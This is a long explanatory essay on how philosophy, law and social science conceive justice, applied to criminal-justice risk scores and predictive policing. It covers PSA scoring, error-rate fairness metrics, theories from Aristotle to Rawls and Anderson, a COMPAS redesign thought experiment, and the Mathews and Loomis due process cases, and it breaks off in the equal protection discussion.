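# How philosophy, law and social science define justice, and what that means for fairness in AI used by courts and police

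## What do risk scores and predictive policing do, and why ask whether they are just?

Police forces, courts, prisons and parole boards use statistical tools to estimate where crime will happen and what particular people will do. A *risk assessment tool* uses a scoring system to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again, miss court or reoffend. *Predictive policing* is the use of data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police know where to direct their attention. Some tools use machine learning, in which a computer works out the scoring rule from past cases, but many are simple checklists with points.

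People ask whether risk scores are fair because the scores can affect a person's liberty. They disagree about the answer partly because they start from different ideas of justice. Philosophers ask what each person has a claim to. Lawyers ask which treatment a person can challenge and on what grounds. Social scientists study how people experience authority and how institutions distribute harm.

### Where the tools enter a case

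Police use predictive tools as early as patrol, before there is any suspect. Place-based tools use records of past crime to forecast where, and often when, crime is likely to cluster. Person-based tools rank individuals by their chance of committing a crime or becoming the victim of one. The US Department of Justice, in a December 2024 report on AI in criminal justice, points out that neither kind recommends a response. If a tool flags a few city blocks on a Friday night, someone still has to decide whether to send a patrol car, fix the street lights or send a social worker. Much of the fairness of the arrangement depends on that decision.

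Police use other tools around an arrest. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) describes alert systems in dispatch and records software that warn officers about a person before they meet him, and gang databases that classify people by their associates and behaviour. People may never learn that they were assessed.

The next stage is bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. Scores were promoted here partly as an alternative to money bail. The *Pretrial Risk Assessment Primer* (2019) describes a reform movement that wanted to replace a "resource-based" system, in which people sat in jail because they could not post even a modest bond, with a "risk-based" one. After a conviction, the judge may see an estimate of recidivism (a return to crime) when choosing the sentence. Prison staff then choose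 a facility, a housing unit and programmes for the prisoner. Oddly, most of the tools that prisons use for classification estimate recidivism after release, and tools built to predict misconduct inside the prison are less common, according to the Department of Justice. Finally, parole boards and probation officers use scores to decide whether to release someone and how closely to supervise them.

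Whenever a court or parole board rules on someone's liberty, an official formally makes the decision. Warren and colleagues still class individual risk tools as high-risk, because scores that are only advisory in principle often influence what officials do.

Nobody has a good count of how widely these tools are used in 2026. Warren and colleagues call risk assessment and prediction the most widely deployed class of algorithms in criminal justice, but say that comprehensive data on adoption are limited. The Department of Justice concluded in 2024 that every US state appears to use some form of risk assessment, with considerable local variation. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, an official directory, describes the tools as widely used at six decision points (pretrial release, jail, prison, discretionary release, parole and probation). *Jurisdictional resource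 factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment* (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption is still growing for bail decisions.

It is less clear how widely police use forecasts. The Department of Justice reports that about 90 percent of law enforcement agencies used some form of "hot spots" policing by 2008, but this only means concentrating on places with a lot of crime, which police can do with a map and no forecast. Warren and colleagues record that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, a commercial place-based forecasting system, and that Chicago dropped its Strategic Subjects List, which scored people for their risk of involvement in violence. Other place-based programmes were running in 2024 in cities including Dallas and Newark.

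The Evidence for Justice Lab's *Justice and Artificial Intelligence Tracker (JAI-T)*, a Georgetown University project, was created because there was no central record of which AI tools agencies use. Its first release, in early 2026, covered the 100 largest US cities. According to StateScoop's *New ‘Justice AI Tracker’ watches how police, courts are using AI*, the researchers found five key uses: facial recognition, gun detection, licence-plate readers, review of body-camera footage and help with non-emergency dispatch. Crime forecasting is not on that list, but this is weak evidence of decline because the tracker draws on public information and a police department can run a forecast without announcing it.

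### From a record to a flag

Risk scores are based mostly on a person's age and history with the courts. The Department of Justice found that some tools use more than 100 inputs and others fewer than 10, with a long-term trend towards fewer. Early tools relied on interviewers' impressions of the defendant, and some counted race as a factor; modern ones do not. The simplest tools add up the factors. Others weight them using regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome, and some recent ones use machine learning.

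The scoring rules of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool, are public, so a score can be calculated by hand. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built the tool from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, which cover age, the current and pending charges, past convictions, missed court dates and earlier incarceration. The tool uses these to predict failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each factor.

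Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting while another charge against him is pending. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour and 1 for the missed date. His total of 7 points converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If police had arrested him just after his twenty-third birthday, with everything else the same, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4.

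The violence scale gives a yes-or-no result, with a "violence flag" for anyone who has 4 points or more. Our shoplifter has 2 points here, one for the pending charge and one for the old conviction. If his current charge were for a violent offence, he would have 4 points and get the flag. Without the pending charge, which no court has yet ruled on, that total would be 3 and he would not get the flag.

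A cut-off turns a graded scale into a label. People just above and just below the line can be nearly identical, and a judge who sees only the label cannot tell how close they were to the line. The consequences of a label also depend on the jurisdiction. Each one that adopts the PSA has to write its own matrix matching scores to release conditions, so a score of 5 could bring light supervision in one county and strict supervision in another.

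### A new arrest is not a new offence

The tools predict recorded events such as arrests, which are a rough measure of the crime the public worries about. In the PSA, a "new criminal arrest" includes a citation or summons as well as being taken into custody, and a missed hearing counts when the court issues a warrant or takes similar action.

Arrest data can be wrong in both directions. They count someone who burgles a house undetected as a success, and someone police arrest by mistake as a failure, even if the prosecutor drops the case a week later. The first kind of error must be very common. The Department of Justice cites survey figures for 2022 in which victims or others reported only 41.5 percent of violent crimes and 31.8 percent of property crimes to the police, and it adds that sexual assault and violence between partners are among the offences that the records undercount. A developer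 could predict convictions instead of arrests, which would remove some of the mistaken arrests but miss even more of the offending.

The gap between arrests and offending matters more when it differs between groups or districts. If arrests tracked offending equally well everywhere and for everyone, a tool trained on arrests would still rank people in roughly the right order. But if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct and get higher risk scores. Those arrests can then draw more patrols to the area, which lead to more arrests. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would then be a biased predictor of crime, and checking its predictions against later arrests would not reveal the bias.

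### Four rates from one table

In an invented example, a tool scores 100 people whom a court then releases, and it flags 50 of them as high risk. Two years later, a researcher checks which of the 100 have been arrested again.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Most of the argument about fairness in risk scores is about four fractions from a table like this one.

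- The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that has the predicted outcome: 40 out of 100, or 40 percent.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged: 20 out of 60, or about 33 percent.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had not flagged: 10 out of 40, or 25 percent.
- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who did have a new arrest: 30 out of 50, or 60 percent.

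It is easy to use the wrong denominator for the false positive rate. The 20 people in the top middle cell are a third of everyone who was not arrested and 40 percent of everyone who was flagged. Only the first fraction is the false positive rate, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* at one point defines it as the second. A judge can read along the row to see how often flagged people are later arrested, while the column shows a defendant who will not be arrested his chance of being flagged anyway.

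Moving the cut-off changes three of the four numbers. Suppose the court raises it so that the tool flags only 24 people, 18 of whom are later arrested again. The false positive rate falls to 6 out of 60, or 10 percent, and the positive predictive value rises to 75 percent. But the tool now misses 22 of the 40 people who are arrested again, so the false negative rate rises from 25 to 55 percent. The base rate stays at 40 percent because it describes the people, whatever the cut-off. Statistics cannot settle which cut-off is better, because that depends on how bad it is to detain someone who would not have been arrested again, compared with releasing someone who is.

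Real tools often do worse than this invented one, especially for rare outcomes. The Department of Justice cites a Californian comparison of several bail tools, in which about a sixth to a quarter of people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offence. So for each person the top score identified correctly, three to five others had no such arrest. The scores could still be informative, since a quarter may be far above the rate for defendants in general.

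A false positive also does not show that the score was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a score meaning a 70 percent chance of reoffending is accurate if seven out of ten people with that score reoffend, even though the other three do not. Such a table also cannot classify people whom the judge keeps in jail, because nobody can observe whether they would have been arrested if released.

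### Kinds of justice and kinds of complaint

Four kinds of justice come up in arguments over these tools. *Distributive justice* concerns how benefits and burdens are shared among people. Here the benefits include safety, and the burdens include jail and police attention. *Procedural justice* concerns how an authority reaches a decision, whatever the decision is. *Corrective justice* concerns repairing a wrong that one party has done to another, such as detaining someone because of another person's criminal record. *Retributive justice* concerns punishing people because of what they have done and in proportion to it, so it is hard to reconcile with a sentence that depends on a forecast.

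The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a distinction in 1974 that cuts across these. Sometimes we can work out what a person is due only by looking at how others fare, and sometimes we can do so from that person's case alone. A defendant who says "you held me and released a man with the same record" is making a *comparative* complaint, that he was treated worse than others without good reason. If he says instead "you held me because of a conviction that isn't mine", his complaint is *non-comparative*, because nobody should be treated that way and the court could not defend itself by showing that it makes the same mistake with everybody.

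The two complaints call for different remedies. If a tool has a false positive rate of 33 percent in one neighbourhood and 20 percent in another, the court could remove the disparity by flagging more people in the second until its rate was also 33 percent. That would resolve the comparative complaint about this rate. But people in the first neighbourhood would be no better off, and more people in the second would have a non-comparative complaint. Tests that only check whether groups have equal rates cannot distinguish this remedy from a real improvement.

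Writers don't agree on how to use "fairness" and "justice". Some keep "fairness" for comparative complaints and "justice" for non-comparative ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a rough parallel in US constitutional law, where equal protection mostly covers comparative complaints and due process mostly covers non-comparative ones. Writing on algorithms tends to put both kinds under "fairness", so a tool can count as unfair because it treats two groups differently, because it is inaccurate, or because nobody can see how it works.

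*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) argues that using the word "fairness" loosely has done damage. Different disciplines use the word for different concepts, and the paper attributes part of the rancour over COMPAS, a risk tool that became the field's test case in 2016, to a lack of clarity about how anyone was assessing its fairness. For example, a defendant who was never allowed to see his risk score may call it unfair, and a statistician's finding that error rates are equal across groups would not address his complaint.

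## How do philosophers define justice?

The *Institutes* of Justinian, a Roman legal text from the sixth century, defines justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* still treats this as the most plausible core definition. The definition leaves open what each person is due, but it narrows the subject. Justice concerns the claims of particular people, so a policy that does a lot of good overall can still wrong someone. People can demand justice, but they can only ask for charity or mercy. An injustice also requires someone who could have acted differently, so an early death from cancer is bad luck rather than an injustice.

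The words "constant and perpetual" add the idea of consistency, or treating like cases alike. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls this "formal justice". Officials achieve it by applying the existing rules impartially, whatever the rules are, and Rawls accepts that a slave society could in principle achieve it. He still values it because people living under bad rules can protect themselves a little better if they know what to expect.

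Risk tools that add up points are very good at formal justice. Two defendants with the same answers on the nine factors of the Public Safety Assessment always get the same scores, a consistency nobody could guarantee from two judges. But the scoring rules also determine which cases count as alike, and any reason for treating a twenty-third birthday as a relevant difference has to come from outside those rules.

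### Aristotle on shares and repairs

The division between distributive and corrective justice goes back to Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that a just distribution is proportional, meaning that the ratio between two people's shares matches the ratio between their merits. If merit is measured by money invested, and one business partner invests twice as much as the other, he should get 60 of a profit of 90 and his partner should get 30. Quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones.

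Aristotle added that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but people mean different things by merit. Democrats meant the status of a free man, oligarchs meant wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats meant excellence. Modern theories of distribution still differ on this. Aristotle also counted a lesser evil as a kind of good, so his formula covers burdens as well as benefits and can apply to jail and police stops as well as to profits.

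Merit plays no part in corrective justice. For Aristotle, "it makes no difference whether a good man has defrauded a bad man" or the reverse. The judge considers only the injury and treats the parties as equals. If the partner with 60 steals 10 from the partner with 30, the judge returns the 10 without reconsidering how much each partner should have had. Aristotle admitted that the word "gain" fits badly when one man wounds another, because the attacker has nothing to hand back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better rationale, that people must make up for the harm they cause when they fail to respect others' legitimate interests.

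Corrective justice requires wrongdoers to put right the wrong they did to their victims, even when this doesn't lead to the fairest distribution. The encyclopedia's example is a thief, Bill, who takes Alice's computer. Bill has to give it back even if Alice was already richer than she deserved to be. He also has to do it himself, even if the distribution would be fairer if the state instead gave Alice one of Charles's computers, Charles being richer than either of them.

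If a court jails a man because of someone else's criminal record, he has the same kind of claim, however long his own record is. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, found that the literature on algorithmic fairness largely pursues distributive aims, and that corrective justice appears more often in legal practice. A developer can even out a tool's errors for future defendants without doing anything for the people it has already assessed wrongly.

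### Utilitarianism: the greatest total

Utilitarians think the right rules are those that produce the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. A person is due whatever those rules would give him. Jeremy Bentham, who founded the modern school, called justice "an imaginary personage, feigned for the convenience of discourse". John Stuart Mill took the idea more seriously and argued that "justice" is a name for the requirements that matter most to human well-being, which is why people have a right to insist on them.

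The invented risk tool from the previous section shows how a utilitarian would reason about bail. The tool flagged 50 of 100 people, or 24 with a higher cut-off. Suppose the court jails everyone the tool flags, and jail prevents any new arrest. Raising the cut-off then keeps 26 people out of jail, but 12 of them are arrested again. Keeping those 12 out of jail still counts as a benefit, because jail hurts them too. A utilitarian would therefore raise the cut-off unless the average offence behind those arrests does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as the average stay in jail (26 divided by 12).

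The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three problems with utilitarianism as a theory of justice. First, justice seems to be about things like wages and rights, rather than how much happiness people get from them. If John and Jane are both paid fairly, it is not unjust that John enjoys his wage more. Second, utilitarians care about total happiness and have no separate concern for who gets what. They can reply that an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximising the total often favours equality, but this depends on the facts. If some people were extraordinarily good at turning resources into happiness, utilitarianism would require rules that favour them. Third, what a person has done or been promised matters to a utilitarian only through its effect on the future.

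The utilitarians John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick answered the complaint that their theory ignores what people did in the past. Common sense tells us to reward people for what they achieve, but also to reward only what is to their credit, such as effort. These two principles would lead to quite different pay scales. They thought the only way to choose was to see which scale did the most good.

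### Rawls: terms that anyone could accept

Rawls begins *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, by rejecting this kind of sum. He says each person has "an inviolability founded on justice", so a larger benefit to many people cannot make up for a few people's loss of freedom.

To find better principles, Rawls imagines people choosing the basic terms of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They do not know their class, their talents or even what they value in life, so nobody can tailor the terms to suit himself. They do know that they will want what Rawls calls primary goods, mainly rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He argues that they would choose two principles:

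- *Equal liberty*: each person has the same right to the widest set of basic liberties that everyone can have together. These include the vote, free speech, freedom from assault and freedom from arbitrary arrest.
- *Limits on inequality*: positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. The requirement about the worst-off is the *difference principle*.

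Equal liberty has priority, so a government cannot buy off an infringement of it with economic gains.

To see how the difference principle works, suppose a society has three groups of equal size and can choose between three economies. In the equal economy, each group has an income of 10. In the mixed economy, the groups have 14, 20 and 32, and in the steep economy they have 8, 30 and 70. If well-being rose in proportion to income, a utilitarian would choose the steep economy, because its total of 108 is higher than the mixed economy's 66 and the equal economy's 30. Under the difference principle, the mixed economy is best, because its worst-off group has 14, compared with 10 in the equal economy and 8 in the steep one. Every group would be poorer in the equal economy than in the mixed one.

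The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that people behind the veil would choose utilitarianism instead. Someone with an equal chance of ending up in any of the three groups might well gamble on the steep economy. Rawls originally answered by assuming that the choosers care strongly about securing a decent minimum and little about anything above it. Later he relied more on the idea that they would start from equal shares and allow only inequalities they could justify to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how much the imaginary contract still adds to the argument, since Rawls adjusts it until it yields principles he already finds convincing.

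Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions and said that they do not govern how officials allot particular goods to named individuals. He also largely set aside the theory of punishment, which he treated as part of the study of how to deal with injustice. Someone who uses the difference principle to defend a particular cut-off for a risk score may be right, but is extending Rawls's theory beyond the uses he endorsed.

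Rawls's principle of equal liberty bears more directly on jail. It would forbid a county to jail people because that was cheaper than supervising them. But Rawls lets one basic liberty limit another, so a Rawlsian could still defend jailing a dangerous defendant to protect other people's freedom from assault. His principles set no threshold for how likely the assault would have to be.

### A cake, a trial and a bet

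Rawls also distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In *perfect procedural justice*, we know what the right result is and have a procedure that guarantees it. His example is a group dividing a cake, where the fair result is equal slices. If the person who cuts the cake has to take the last slice, he will cut equally to get the largest slice he can.

A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect procedural justice*. The right result is that the court convicts the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules can guarantee this. Witnesses misremember and evidence disappears, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. Rawls calls this a miscarriage of justice even when nobody is at fault.

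Gambling illustrates *pure procedural justice*, in which the right result is whatever a fair procedure produces. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each person ends up with is fair. But the bets must actually take place, so the possibility of winning someone's money in a fair bet does not justify taking it.

A bail hearing looks like a trial in this scheme, but it is harder to say what the right result would be. One possible standard is that the court should jail only people who would otherwise flee or commit a crime. Even with hindsight, nobody can check whether the people it jailed would have done so. Some people also dispute the standard itself because they think a court should never jail a person for something he has not yet done.

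The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that how an imperfect procedure treats people matters as well as how accurate it is. For example, a procedure can give people a proper chance to put their case, or it can make them reveal humiliating personal information. Two procedures with the same error rate could differ a lot in how well they treat people.

### Nozick: what matters is how it came about

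Robert Nozick, Rawls's best-known libertarian critic, objected in 1974 to judging a distribution by how much each person has. On his *entitlement theory*, people have a right to whatever they acquired legitimately, for instance by gift or contract, from someone who was entitled to it. The chain of transfers must begin with a just first acquisition, such as working a plot of land. If a million people each freely pay a singer ten dollars, she has a right to the ten million dollars, regardless of anyone's need or the resulting inequality. The theory depends on past acquisitions and transfers having been just, and many land titles would fail that test.

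Applied to a defendant, this way of thinking would start from what he has done to lose a liberty he already had, and a forecast is not something he has done. Knowing that a tool flags two groups at equal rates would not help either, because the pattern of flags does not show whether the court was entitled to jail any particular person.

### Two kinds of egalitarian

Many philosophers since Rawls have thought that justice requires some kind of equality, but they disagree about which kind. Richard Arneson (1999) summarises the aim of *luck egalitarians* as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. On this view, everyone starts with a claim to an equal share (of resources, welfare or opportunity, depending on the author), and shares may become unequal only through people's own choices or faults.

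Luck and choice are hard to separate in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pianist who chose to practise for years but would probably not have done so without an early sign of talent. Criminal records raise the same difficulty. Carrying drugs may be a man's choice, but living on a street where police search people is largely luck, and a single entry in his criminal record reflects both.

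Elizabeth Anderson (1999) thinks luck egalitarians misunderstand the point of equality. To find out who deserves compensation, the state would have to make people prove that they lack talent and are not just lazy, which she considers humiliating. Her alternative, *relational equality*, is about how people relate to one another. On this view, people are entitled, simply because they are citizens, to the freedoms and abilities they need to escape oppression and take part in society as equals. Once everyone has these, she objects to inequalities of wealth mainly when rich people can use their money to buy political influence or dominate others.

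Arneson replied that equal relations matter only because they make people's lives go better. Anderson answered that racially segregated schools would have been wrong even if the black pupils had been so resilient that segregation did them no psychological harm, because it branded them as inferior. But she would accept separating pupils by race during an epidemic of a flu that was deadly only to one race, since the reason would express no contempt. For Anderson, equality limits the reasons on which a state may act, and a table of error rates does not record anyone's reasons.

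She does allow courts to punish convicts by taking away some of the freedoms of equal citizenship. The case of a defendant whom no court has convicted is harder, and it comes up later, in the discussion of pretrial tools.

### Communities and structures

Communitarians doubt that one set of principles could suit every society. According to *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026), Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer argued that liberals like Rawls neglect how much communities shape people's identities and values. On this view, a community's traditions set the shared standards for which goods matter and what its members can claim.

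One problem with this view is that it's hard to say which community counts. A state legislature and the residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood may have very different ideas about what jail is for. The view also gives little help to someone who rejects their community's standards, and Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka warn that it can turn into a demand for conformity.

Iris Marion Young wrote about *structural injustice*, disadvantage that social arrangements can together produce without any one person doing wrong. A possible example is the loop in which patrols produce arrest records and those records lead to more patrols. Even if dispatchers, officers, developers and judges all follow the rules, people from a heavily patrolled district may be more likely to go to jail than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

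Philosophers disagree about whether that is an injustice or only a misfortune. David Estlund argued in 2024 that to call something an injustice is to express a grievance, and that a grievance makes sense only against someone who is culpable. Other critics think we can hold the individuals liable even though they neither intended nor foresaw the result. On another view, the outcome is unjust if people could prevent it by acting together and have so far failed to. I find it hard to see how the dispatcher in the example is culpable, but the city could change how it uses the arrest records.

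### One tool, six designs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no general theory accounts for most of our firm convictions about justice, and that we will have to settle for partial theories for particular areas of life. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka sort Western theories into six conceptions without choosing among them, and compare them by which goods are at stake, who receives them and on what basis. Then, in a thought experiment, they imagine how someone who held each conception would redesign COMPAS, the risk tool at the centre of the 2016 controversy.

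| Conception | Basis | Recipients | Goods | What the redesigned tool would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Achievement in the market | Individuals in a society | Material goods | Put a price on release and process the payment |
| Socialism | Individual need, assessed collectively | Individuals in a society | Material goods | Assess what jail would do to a person's job, home and dependants |
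| Fundamental rights | Being human | Everyone | Rights, liberties and capabilities | State the grounds for detention, keep records and handle challenges, if there is a tool at all |
| Utilitarianism | Need, measured impersonally | Everyone | Well-being | Weigh the harm of detention against the harm of release |
| Communitarianism | Achievement by the community's values | Members of the community | Well-being | Apply standards that come from the community |
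| Social justice | Needs that groups define for themselves | Members of groups, especially marginalised ones | Rights, liberties and capabilities | Measure what the affected groups decide it should, if they want it |

Only the utilitarian design centres on prediction, so Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka place COMPAS closest to utilitarianism. COMPAS scores estimate the harm that might follow if a court releases someone. They also note that money bail already resembles the capitalist design. By their classification, then, the reformers who wanted to replace money bail with risk scores were moving from capitalism towards utilitarianism.

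COMPAS is at best half of a utilitarian tool, though, because it estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend but not the harm that jail would do to him and his family. A judge who treats a high score as a reason for jail without considering that harm is not doing what a utilitarian would recommend. Classifying COMPAS as utilitarian also describes only its design, not what its developers believed.

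Someone who starts from fundamental rights may not want any tool that scores defendants on what they are likely to do. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka give two reasons. A defendant cannot examine or contest an opaque score. Even if he could see how the score worked, he could not contest a prediction about what he is likely to do in the way he could contest an accusation about what he did.

Publishing a tool's scoring rules, as was done for the Public Safety Assessment, largely answers the complaint about opacity. The complaint about prediction is harder to answer, although I think the claim that a prediction cannot be challenged at all is overstated. A defendant can show that his record wrongly lists a missed court date, or that the tool predicts badly for people like him. He cannot prove at the hearing that he will not commit a crime next year. But a judge who jails people as dangerous without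 using a score is also predicting, so this objection applies as much to preventive detention as to the tool.

These definitions of justice help explain why the argument over COMPAS kept repeating without being resolved. Some critics said that the tool made too many mistakes, which a utilitarian can accept as a reason to improve it. Others objected that the mistakes fell unevenly on racial groups, or that the people who bore them had no say in what the tool measured, a problem that better predictions would not fix.

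### What the map leaves out

Some theories fit the grid badly. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka class every basis as either achievement or need, so they have to put "being human" under achievement. They treat utilitarians as distributing by need, but a utilitarian would give more to a person who needed little if that person gained the most from it. They keep Rawls's equal liberty in their account of fundamental rights but give the difference principle no role in the redesign. The grid has no row for luck egalitarianism or Anderson's relational equality.

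The capitalist design is also a doubtful representation of the views of Nozick, whom they class as a capitalist. He defended voluntary exchange, and a man who pays the state to let him out of jail is hardly doing so voluntarily.

The map omits retribution because it covers only theories of distribution. That is a serious gap for a tool that judges may consult at sentencing. Adding a seventh row for retribution might not fix it, since Rawls called it "completely misleading" to treat distributive and retributive justice as mirror images. He denied that income should reward moral desert, but accepted that in a just society punishment falls on people who have done wrong. The map also omits corrective justice, and none of the six designs would compensate someone a court had wrongly jailed.

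Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka acknowledge that they leave out non-Western thought, and they mention Mogobe Ramose's work on ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others. Some of this thought may already be in the table under another name. One of their examples of communitarian practice is the sentencing circle, in which community members help decide how to respond to an offence. Canadian courts drew on Indigenous traditions when they adopted the practice. The aim of a circle is to restore the offender's place in the community, which is difficult to describe as handing out a good to a recipient on some basis.

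## How does the law define fair treatment, and what does it allow an algorithm to do?

A defendant who thinks a risk score is unjust can challenge it in court only if he has a legal claim. He has to point to a rule that protects him and to an official or agency that broke it. He also needs evidence the judge will accept and a remedy the judge can grant. Victims of what Iris Marion Young called structural injustice often cannot establish a claim, because there may be nobody who broke a rule.

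In the United States, the two constitutional claims that matter most for risk scores are due process, which concerns the procedure behind a decision, and equal protection, which concerns how the state treated one person compared with others. Legislatures can also create claims by statute and later remove them.

### How much procedure a score requires

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". *Due process* is the legal guarantee of a fair procedure, and how much procedure a person gets depends on what he stands to lose. Judges often work this out with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reviewing his file, and offered him a hearing only afterwards. The US Supreme Court decided that this was enough, after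 weighing three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost

To apply this to a risk score, take the 22-year-old shoplifter who scored 5 out of 6 on the Public Safety Assessment. Suppose the missed court date on his record belongs to another man with the same name. Without it, his points would drop from 7 to 6 and his score from 5 to 4.

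The first factor strongly favours him, because the government can repay benefits it stopped by mistake but cannot give back three weeks in jail. The second depends largely on what the court shows him. If he sees only the number 5, probably nobody will notice the other man's missed court date. If he sees the nine factors and the answers, he can quickly spot the mistake, and his lawyer can use the published points to prove that it changed the score. The third factor hardly counts against him, since the county would only have to give him a sheet of paper. So he has a strong claim to see the factors and answers.

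He would have a much weaker claim to cross-examine a statistician at the bail hearing. An expert might show that the tool predicts badly for people like him, which is a different kind of error. But the county could find that out with a single validation study, which compares past predictions with what happened, and give the results to every defendant. Calling experts to thousands of short hearings would be expensive, and most of their testimony would be repetitive. The Court in *Mathews* also judged procedures by how they work in typical cases, so one defendant's unusual need for an expert would carry little weight.

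Under *Mathews*, a procedure is worth having if it prevents enough mistakes to justify its cost. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that this leaves out dignity, including a person's interest in taking part in decisions about their own life. If a county could show that hearings never changed anyone's score, it would have little reason under the three factors to keep holding them.

The *Mathews* test also has limited reach in criminal cases. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the Supreme Court declined to use it for state rules of criminal procedure and asked instead whether a rule offends a deeply rooted principle of justice. But in 2005 the Court applied the test to how Ohio chose prisoners for a "supermax" prison. The test is therefore a more reliable guide to the use of scores in prison classification than at sentencing.

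### Eric Loomis and the secret weights

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing mentions *Mathews* only in passing. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, on which he scored high for risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism.

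The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still used them to argue for a tougher sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

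Loomis argued on three grounds that using COMPAS violated due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three but put conditions on how judges could use the scores.

His first argument was about accuracy. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could check its list of 21 questions and answers, one of which recorded 12 earlier arrests, and was free to argue that the score was wrong. But the secrecy limited his challenge. He could have corrected the number of arrests, but unlike the shoplifter, he had no way to work out whether 10 arrests would have given him a lower score than 12.

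Second, Loomis argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person. It quoted the state's Department of Corrections, which said that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even if he had never committed a violent offence. The court thought that a sentence determined by such a score might well violate due process, but that a judge who weighed the score with other evidence would have more information about the defendant.

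The third argument was about COMPAS's use of sex. The two sides disagreed about how the tool took sex into account, because its method was secret. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify people of both sexes. The court also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

Wisconsin judges may therefore consider a COMPAS score, under these conditions:

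- They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- It may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.
- They must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.
- The presentence report must warn them that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies suggest the tool overclassifies minority offenders as high-risk, that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and that it was not developed for sentencing.

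The first condition seems hard for a judge to follow consistently, because the court also approved of using scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. A high score then helps to send someone to prison who might have been diverted with a low one. The sentencing judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted that the score had carried little or no weight. *Loomis* therefore gives the clearest guidance on scores that do not affect the sentence, which defendants have the least reason to challenge.

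Two justices agreed with the result but raised concerns. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson complained that the court had refused a brief from Northpointe, even though it had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and learned little. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

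### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court never decided whether a state may score men and women differently. Such a claim would have alleged *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. When a government classifies people by race, judges apply *strict scrutiny*, which few policies survive. The government must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Judges are somewhat more lenient about classifications by sex.

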